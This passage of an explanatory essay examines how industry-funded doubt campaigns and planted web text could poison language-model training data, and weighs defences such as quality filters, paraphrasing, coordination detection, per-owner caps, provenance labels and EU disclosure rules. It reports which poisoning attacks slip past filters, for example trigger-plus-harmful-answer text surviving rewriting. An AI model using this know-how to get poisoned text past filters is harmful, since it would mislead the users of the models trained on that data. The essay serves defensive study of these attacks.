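where R is how common that type of document is in the reference set and W is how common it is on the ordinary web. A type that makes up 2 percent of the reference set but 0.1 percent of the web scores 2/2.1, or 0.95. A type that makes up 10 percent of both scores only 0.5, although it is five times as common in the reference set. A high score therefore means that a page is unlike typical web text as well as like the reference text. In several of the researchers' tests, models trained only on the highest-scoring pages became worse at predicting the reference text. This makes a campaign's job easier,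 because its articles don't have to imitate any particular source closely.

Style alone can change whether a page passes a filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Across the three classifiers they tested, between 5 and 7 percent of pages went from failing to passing. Most pages still failed. Part of the error comes from the large model that supplied the grades. On 100 pages, most of them chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a great deal, human graders gave scores 0.77 points lower than a large model did.

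Older evidence also suggests that the long, impersonal reports think tanks publish would score well. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, a 2020 model, and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The researchers also found no clear relationship between the filter's scores for news sources and ratings of how factual those sources were.

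Quality filters also let through outright errors. Zhang and colleagues studied anti-AI tools and found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 percent of the code samples from Poison Fountain. A public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6 percent of the samples, compared with 95.0 percent of genuine code. Another tool produces nonsense pages, and adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. Graf and colleagues planted a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic.

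None of these studies tested advocacy, but doing so would take few resources. Researchers could run the tobacco and oil industries' surviving fact sheets through FineWeb-Edu's classifier, alongside health and science agencies' pages on the same subjects, and compare the scores.

The filter can also disadvantage honest writers. Gururangan and colleagues found that newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. If that pattern holds for other writing, a filter could discard residents' complaints about a factory's emissions and keep the owner's polished report on them.

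### Rewriting and comments

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They took poisoned pages that had passed every filter, split them into passages of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

The rewriting removed crude attacks from nearly all documents. Random characters planted to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents, and an attack that depended on exact repetition survived in 1.0 percent. In an attack that paired a trigger with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7 percent of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70.0 percent. Claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent.

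A good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, including any sponsor's claim. About half of the surviving product claims lost their question-and-answer format, which might make them less likely to survive post-training. But a front group's article has no such format to lose, and rewriting leaves it in an encyclopedic style that readers and classifiers associate with reliability.

Graf and colleagues propose changing the software that extracts text from pages so that it recognises comments and either discards them or filters them separately from the article. A crude comment could then no longer get into the training data just because it sits on a good page. Developers could also compare snapshots of the same page. If a recipe page had three comments in March and has a fourth in June praising the additive, they would check the new text more closely. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so developers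 already have many of the snapshots they would need. Finally, they could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

Removing all comments would also remove patients' accounts of side effects, corrections from readers and much of the explanatory discussion that developers want, so filtering comments separately seems better. Website owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting how often people can post. A few software makers could have a large effect, because 85.2 percent of the pages with comments used WordPress. But none of these measures would stop a front group's report, because the planted text is the page itself.

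### Finding publishers that work together

A campaign needs many documents that agree, so developers could look for groups of related documents instead of judging each one alone. Websites with the same owner often share a server or the code that counts their visitors, even when the owner's name is hidden. Another clue is a burst of publishing, such as the Hanover Institute's 124 reports in nine days. To find paraphrases, software can turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group documents whose numbers are close. Forty reworded versions of the additive article would probably fall into one group, even though deduplication had kept them all.

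Deduplication could help if developers kept its records. When the software finds the same press release on 60 sites and deletes 59 copies, the list of sites shows who distributes text for whom.

Honest publishers leave traces similar to those of a coordinated campaign. When a journal publishes a large study of the additive, hundreds of news outlets report the same finding within a day, in different words. Cancer charities publish similar advice every year on World No Tobacco Day. A developer would therefore need several clues at once, such as forty articles that make the same argument in the same week on sites that share a server.

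Looking for odd documents one at a time doesn't work nearly as well. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 ordinary ones in a mathematics training set, then tried three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most combinations found none of the planted examples, and the best missed most of them. Planted articles on the web would be harder to spot because the text around them would be far more varied.

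Detecting coordination would also do little against a literature campaign, which may consist of a handful of papers published over 15 years under different authors' names, with no burst of publications. Most of the text that spreads the campaign's claim comes from honest researchers who cite those papers.

### Limiting what one owner can contribute

Once a developer knows which pages belong together, it can limit how many of them enter the corpus. For the additive with 40 studies, the manufacturer's 240 accurate articles raised the share of documents about studies that found no link from 20 percent (80 of 400) to 50 percent (320 of 640).

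Suppose the manufacturer spreads its articles evenly over 12 websites, and the developer accepts at most ten documents per subject from each site. Then 120 articles remain, and the share falls to 38 percent. If the developer knows one company owns all 12 sites and applies the limit to the company, ten articles remain and the share is 22 percent, close to where it started. The limit works even though every article is accurate, and the developer doesn't have to decide who is right about the additive.

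A limit on each site's total output would cut articles from the BBC and *The Guardian* long before it affected a front group with 200 pages. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of domains supplied 75 percent of the documents in OpenWebText, a public copy of the corpus used for GPT-2, with those two news sites at the top. The limit therefore has to apply to each subject separately. Wikipedia and PubMed Central would need exemptions because they carry the work of many people, but exempting PubMed Central would also protect a literature campaign.

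### Checking the claims

Developers could also have a language model read each document and reject those with false claims. The Olmo team already had a model with 12 billion parameters read the first page of each of about 156 million academic PDFs to screen for personal information. The team describes no similar check of whether the papers' claims were true.

Checking all the web text would take more computing but would still be feasible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, while running a trained model on text takes about two. Running a 12-billion-parameter model on the 8.1 trillion web tokens that the Olmo team had collected would take about 18 percent of the computing used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters. If a keyword search first picked out the 8 percent of text on sensitive subjects, that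 share would fall to about 1.5 percent.

Choosing what to check the claims against is harder. A model that relies on its own knowledge learned it from earlier web text, so a campaign that had influenced the model would also influence what it removed. A list of settled findings from expert bodies is safer, though somebody has to write it and keep it current. Either method would catch the claim about gravity in Australia. A list could also catch an article stating that no study has linked the additive to cancer. But the statement that eight well-conducted studies found no link is true, so it would pass these checks and the medical knowledge-graph screen for vaccine claims. A checker could also delete rebuttals by mistake.

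### Removing a subject or removing one side

Filtering can work very well when developers want a model to know nothing about a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. For pretraining, they kept the 91.6 percent of documents that passed a keyword search and discarded the rest. In a shorter final stage of training, one version of the filter also used a small classifier to keep documents that the keyword search had wrongly flagged. The classifier needed less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

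The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous biology when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, which kept the models from comparing the options for clues. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. These models also largely resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

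A developer could use the same method to remove everything about the additive, but the model could not then warn anyone about it. Removing only the manufacturer's side is much harder because warnings and reassurances use the same words, so a keyword search cannot separate them. Mistakes also matter more. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much because losing some harmless biology did little damage, but removing too much from one side of the additive question would skew the model's answer.

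O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Doubt can involve both. A particular objection to a rat study may appear in only a few articles, which a developer could remove. But models can learn to write "more research is needed" from thousands of papers on other subjects.

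Even a perfect filter on training data would not stop a model from using material it retrieves. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models trained on filtered data used it well.

### A guarantee and its price

One defence comes with a mathematical guarantee and doesn't need to recognise planted text at all. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate groups, train one model on each group, and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each item to a group using only the item's own content, so adding an item changes only one group and therefore at most one vote. If the winning answer has A votes and the runner-up has B, an attacker who adds or removes up to

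(A − B) / 2

items, rounded down, cannot change the result. A small adjustment covers ties.

Suppose a developer trains 11 models and asks each one whether the additive causes cancer. Eight output yes and three output no. The formula gives (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. In the worst case, two planted documents land in two different groups and change two votes from yes to no, leaving yes ahead by six to five. A third document in another group could reverse the result.

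The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, so protection against many documents requires many models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on image recognition. With 1,200 models trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the system was 95.9 percent accurate, and the answers for half the test images were safe against at least 448 added or removed images. On a harder set of 50,000 colour photographs, 50 models reached 70.2 percent accuracy, with a guarantee of nine images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7 percent and the guarantee to five images.

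Voting is impractical for a large language model. Protection against 10,000 planted articles would take at least 20,000 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting Olmo 3's training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens among them would give each about 300 million tokens, roughly a ninth of what Graf and colleagues used for their smallest model. The developer would also have to run all 20,000 models to answer each question and find a way to count votes on free-form text. A better design may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting schemes like this one are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

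Grouping the data by website would help somewhat, because all of a site's pages would then affect only one model's vote. Defending against the 11 known Clock Tower X sites would require at least 22 models instead of thousands. But each model would train on less than a twentieth of the data, and a campaign could respond by buying more domains.

### What happens to honest dissent

A filter against doubt can also remove claims that are correct. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. The Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was usually responsible, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. A filter built in 1985 to protect the accepted explanation would have removed their work. Medical authorities took about a decade to recommend antibiotics, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

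Official lists of facts can be wrong too. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". In July, 239 scientists backed a public appeal to recognise airborne spread, which the organisation accepted in 2021. For about a year, a claim-checker that used the official position would have deleted correct documents. A filter for coordination might also have flagged them, because the appeal was organised and the news coverage came in a burst.

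Even a fairly accurate filter can remove more honest text than paid text. Suppose 1,000 documents express doubt about the additive, and the manufacturer paid for 100 of them. A filter that catches 80 percent of the paid documents and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others removes 80 paid documents and 90 honest ones. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned images and captions, warns that removing an item should not count as proof that its contributor meant harm.

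Sponsors of doubt campaigns could also turn the filter against their critics. Monsanto secretly organised demands for the retraction of a critical paper, and a company could similarly lobby developers to treat its critics as a source of misinformation. With glyphosate, it isn't clear whose doubt a filter should remove, because regulators and the cancer agency disagree. A filter based on regulators' conclusions would delete documents that support the agency's finding, while one based on that finding would delete many documents written by regulators.

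Developers can best protect dissent by filtering for how a source behaves, regardless of what it concludes. Marshall and Warren published a few papers under their own names, with new evidence that others could test. Neither a limit on each owner's output nor a search for hidden site networks would have affected those papers. Developers can also reduce the weight of suspicious text instead of deleting it, so the model still learns that the argument exists. Adding no new filters wouldn't protect dissent either, because quality classifiers already discard documents for their style, which is more likely to exclude an honest critic without a communications budget than a well-funded front group.

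This reply is convincing for site networks and many front groups, but much less so for a literature campaign. The glyphosate review of 2000 was a single journal article under the names of three outside scientists. It differed from honest work in who had written it, but resembled honest work in everything these filters can measure.

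## Whether source records and disclosure would expose a campaign

Provenance is a record of where a document appeared, whether anyone has altered it, who wrote it and who paid for it. Software can easily record the first two. Common Crawl already stores each page's address, the time its crawler saved the page and a digital fingerprint of the contents. But the companies in the tobacco, sugar and pesticide files hid who had written a text or paid for it, and software can't record that unless somebody discloses it. They seldom hid where the text appeared, and had no need to alter it afterwards.

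### Signatures and fingerprints

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, so anyone with the original hash can detect the change. A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that text. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others have developed Content Credentials, a standard for attaching signed records like these to files, mainly pictures and video.

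Digital signatures would stop some attacks on a corpus. Doppelgänger, the Russian operation behind the RRN site, also imitated the websites of *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*. If those newspapers signed their articles, a developer could reject the imitations automatically.

The ghostwritten glyphosate review of 2000 would have passed the same check, because the journal really did publish it. A signature confirms who issued a text without showing that its claims are true, so a developer who gave signed text extra weight would have helped Monsanto. Requiring the authors to sign as well would have changed little, since all three had already agreed to put their names on the paper.

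### Training with source labels

In ordinary pretraining, a model gets a document's text without its web address. Several teams have tested the effect of adding a label that shows the source.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and measured how much knowledge they stored. One-eighth of the training text was useful biographies, and each fact in them appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies, which covered so many other people that each fact appeared only rarely. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the models could store by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful document, without telling the models what it meant, the reduction was only a factor of two.

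This is encouraging for facts that appear mainly on a few good websites. But a model gained little from the junk because the facts in it hardly ever recurred. A doubt campaign repeats the same argument on many pages, so its text would count as useful by this standard.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled real web pages by putting each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90 percent of training. They left the names out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Users could also steer the model by starting a prompt with a web address. On one set of commonsense questions, it scored 60.9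 percent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent with that of the message board 4chan.

The average score stayed at 56.7 percent when the researchers replaced every domain name with a random string. The labels therefore seem to help by showing the model which documents come from the same website, even if it can't recognise a reputable name. If the additive's manufacturer spread its articles over 12 websites, domain labels would put them in 12 separate groups. Labelling the articles by owner would group them together, but only if the developer knew who owned the websites.

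Labels can also make models perform worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2025) tested models on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up on longer prompts. Many questions to chatbots are short and have no source label.

A model may also learn for itself which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, using random strings in place of their names. Separate documents defined the strings, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and each definition began with one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the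 answers to the training questions, while those with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, all correct, without any questions. In tests, the model made more use of the new definitions with the first tag.

The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models. The one exception came when the researchers asked directly what a string stood for. The model then did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers were unsure why.

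In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it helped the model predict other documents. A front group that contradicts most of the corpus might therefore lose influence, but the glyphosate review would probably gain it, because it appeared in a journal alongside honest papers and hundreds of later documents cite it.

These results are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that the apparent credibility of sources made no clear difference in finetuning, even though the two seem to conflict. Krasheninnikov's model could learn from each tag's perfectly consistent record, while Slocum's documents all supported the same claim, so nothing in them showed that one source was more accurate than another. A real corpus contains some evidence of which sources are more accurate, but that evidence is less consistent than in Krasheninnikov's data.

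None of these experiments labelled text by sponsor. Slocum's models learned plausible claims even from documents that began with a warning that they were false, so a "paid for by the manufacturer" label probably wouldn't stop a model from learning an article's claims. Sponsor labels might work better for steering the model, as Gao's domain names did. Researchers could test this by training a small model on labelled articles about an invented additive, then asking about its safety with the manufacturer's label in the prompt, with a regulator's label, and with no label. The answers without a label would matter most, because people normally wouldn't include one.

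### Tracing an answer to its source

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to get a model to cite the documents it had learned from. They further trained an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 documents about invented people, each with its own identifier. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to add an identifier to its answers, and tested it on the other half. The model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and ranked the right document first for 47.3 percent of those correct answers.

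To reach that figure, the researchers had to repeat the identifier after every sentence, which lengthened the training text by about 80 percent. The task was also easier than tracing a campaign's claim, because each fact belonged to only one document, while a campaign's claim may appear in hundreds. A model could correctly cite an honest paper that had repeated the claim without helping the reader identify the sponsor.

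In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that works without special training. It searches the training data of the institute's Olmo models for long word-for-word matches with an answer and shows the matching documents within seconds. The institute warns that a match does not prove the document caused the answer. The tool also misses paraphrases, so if an answer reworded the manufacturer's argument, the tool might not find any of the manufacturer's articles.

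Influence functions can pick up paraphrases too. They estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Roger Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, but the calculation takes a lot of computing power and its results are approximate. Both methods also require access to the training data, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

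The table shows what each kind of record would have revealed about the glyphosate review before Monsanto's emails came out in 2017.

| Record or tool | What it would have shown | Would it have revealed Monsanto's part? |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | A respected toxicology journal published the review | No |
| Hash | Nobody had altered the text | No |
| Publisher's signature | The journal approved exactly this text | No |
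| Source label in training | The review belongs with the journal's other papers | No |
| Search for matching words | An answer shares wording with the review or a document quoting it | No |
| Influence estimate | The review may have affected an answer | No |
| Acknowledgements | The authors thanked Monsanto scientists | Partly |
| Retraction database | Nothing, because the retraction came in 2025 | No |

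### Funding statements, retractions and archives

Most scientific journals now ask authors to name their funders and declare financial interests. Crossref, an organisation that registers journal articles, collects funders' names in a form that software can read, though many publishers don't supply them. A developer could attach this information to each paper before training.

A funder's name is useful but weak evidence. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. If 60 percent of independent studies favoured a product, about 80 percent of sponsored ones would. Most of those favourable sponsored studies might have reached the same conclusion with public money, so deleting them all would be a mistake. Labelling studies by funder would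 let the developer keep them but limit how much of the text on one subject comes from a single funder.

Funding statements are also useful only if they are honest. A developer who labeled the 2016 glyphosate papers using their declaration of interests would have recorded a false statement about Monsanto's role as fact.

Front groups can disclose even less. American charities file annual accounts, but most can keep their donors' names out of the public version. The US government's Open Payments database lists payments to doctors from makers of drugs and medical devices, but it doesn't cover payments from pesticide or food companies.

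Even an honest disclosure can get lost before it reaches the reader. Chatbots can leave out the sponsorship notices on the Clock Tower X and Hanover Institute sites. Hanover puts its notice in the footer, and the software that extracts text for a corpus often discards footers. Developers could search the raw pages for phrases such as "paid for by" and save the notices as labels before extracting the text. They could also label sites that foreign governments' contractors name in filings to the US Department of Justice.

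Retractions are easier to use. The Retraction Watch Database, which has been free since Crossref acquired it in 2023, lists tens of thousands of retracted papers and the reasons for retraction. Most papers have a unique identification number, so a developer could easily match the list against a corpus. This would now catch the glyphosate review, but not the papers that repeat its conclusion or papers that journals corrected without retracting, such as those from 2016.

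The opened industry archives could provide better labels, because they contain records of payments and drafts that authors did not declare. Researchers could compare names in the tobacco companies' payment records with author names on papers from the same years, check each match by hand, and label the papers that a company had paid for or edited. They could then use those papers to test programs meant to detect hidden sponsorship.

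Training such a program on the archives would be riskier. Most of the examples concern cigarettes and many are decades old, so the program might learn to recognise tobacco research or old-fashioned prose. The archives also contain only exposed campaigns, which may differ from those that stayed hidden.

### Europe's training-data summaries

Outsiders can't apply any of these labels to a commercial model unless they know what text it learned from. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The rule took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide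 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to name the large public datasets they used, describe their own crawlers and say when they collected the data. For the total amount of text, they choose one of three ranges, the largest being anything above 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to give the share that came from each source, and the template has no field for who wrote or paid for the text. They also don't have to report pages that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, so the rule doesn't cover the tests in which chatbots cited the Hanover Institute.

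The form requires companies to list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, which could help expose a site network or a front group. The list would include quite small sites. In the web corpus that Gao and colleagues used, a domain needed only about 100 documents to be in the top 2 percent, so a think tank with 200 reports in the corpus would probably appear on the list. But the requirement applies only to pages the company crawled itself. If the reports came through Common Crawl, the company would name only Common Crawl.

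Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thinks should have one but for which it could not find one.

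The summaries contain little that would help anyone trace a campaign. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no company had named the websites it crawled, and that most had not said which releases of Common Crawl they used. The release matters because most of the Pravda pages in Common Crawl arrived within a single year, so a researcher who doesn't know which release a company used can't tell whether those pages were available to it.

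In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) begins its answer about domains with a general description of the kinds of content it crawled. In its evaluation of *Claude Opus 5*, the lab notes that Anthropic describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl, and gives the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. Pleias, a small French company, received an A+ on both measures for two of its models, so a company can fill in the form properly.

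The lab assigned these grades itself, and the regulator may judge the summaries differently. Companies can point out that the European Commission asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. But the Commission's form explicitly includes domain names, so the lab has the stronger case on that point. The AI Office, which enforces the rule for the Commission, sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

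California has a similar law, with much the same results. In January 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given broad descriptions with no details of individual datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a Stanford paper, compares such rules with nutrition labels and argues that their designers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

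Better enforcement would help researchers find known site networks, because they could search a published list for the networks' domains. It would help much less with literature campaigns, because a complete list would have included the publisher of the glyphosate review along with thousands of other respectable sites.

### Exposure and retraining

If a developer pretrained a new model every year, the glyphosate review of 2000 could have entered 17 successive models before anyone had a reason to remove it, and the sugar industry's 1967 review could have entered 49. Other cases were exposed much faster. The emails about the 2016 glyphosate papers became public within about a year, and reporters identified the Hanover Institute's client within weeks.

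The rate of one new pretraining run a year is an assumption. Companies release new versions far more often, but they seldom say which ones share a pretraining run. The AI Accountability Lab lists seven versions of Claude Opus, from 4.1 to 5.5, all released since the European rule took effect in August 2025.

Frequent retraining helps once a campaign has been exposed, because the developer can leave the text out of the next run at little extra cost. If the developer has recorded which web address and crawl each document came from, and kept that record even when a language model rewrote the page, it can find the original text and everything derived from it. Otherwise it would have to search for the wording, which might miss the rewritten versions.

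Deleting the original text may not remove the claim. For example, a developer would want to keep most of the papers that cite the glyphosate review, and some of them may repeat its claims. New models also learn partly from text that older models wrote. If an older model had learned the manufacturer's doubts about the additive, it could repeat them in that text, even after the developer had deleted every article the manufacturer paid for. On the European form, companies are asked to name the models that generated such text. That would show which older model to check, but nobody could tell from a generated document which articles had shaped it.

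In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues proposed a design that makes text easier to withdraw. They trained a model only on text with little legal risk, such as public-domain books, and kept riskier text in a separate store that the model retrieves from when it answers. Deleting a document from the store removes its influence immediately. Adding the store closed about 90 percent of the performance gap with a model trained on riskier text. They designed this for copyright disputes, but a developer could also use the store for text whose funding is unknown, though that includes most text on the web.

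Models already in use would keep what they had learned. A company can move its customers to a newer model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Developers can check whether removing the exposed documents makes a difference. They could train two small models on the same corpus, leaving those documents out for one of them, and ask both the same questions about glyphosate. If the answers matched, then probably either the claim had also reached the models through other documents or the exposed documents had little effect.
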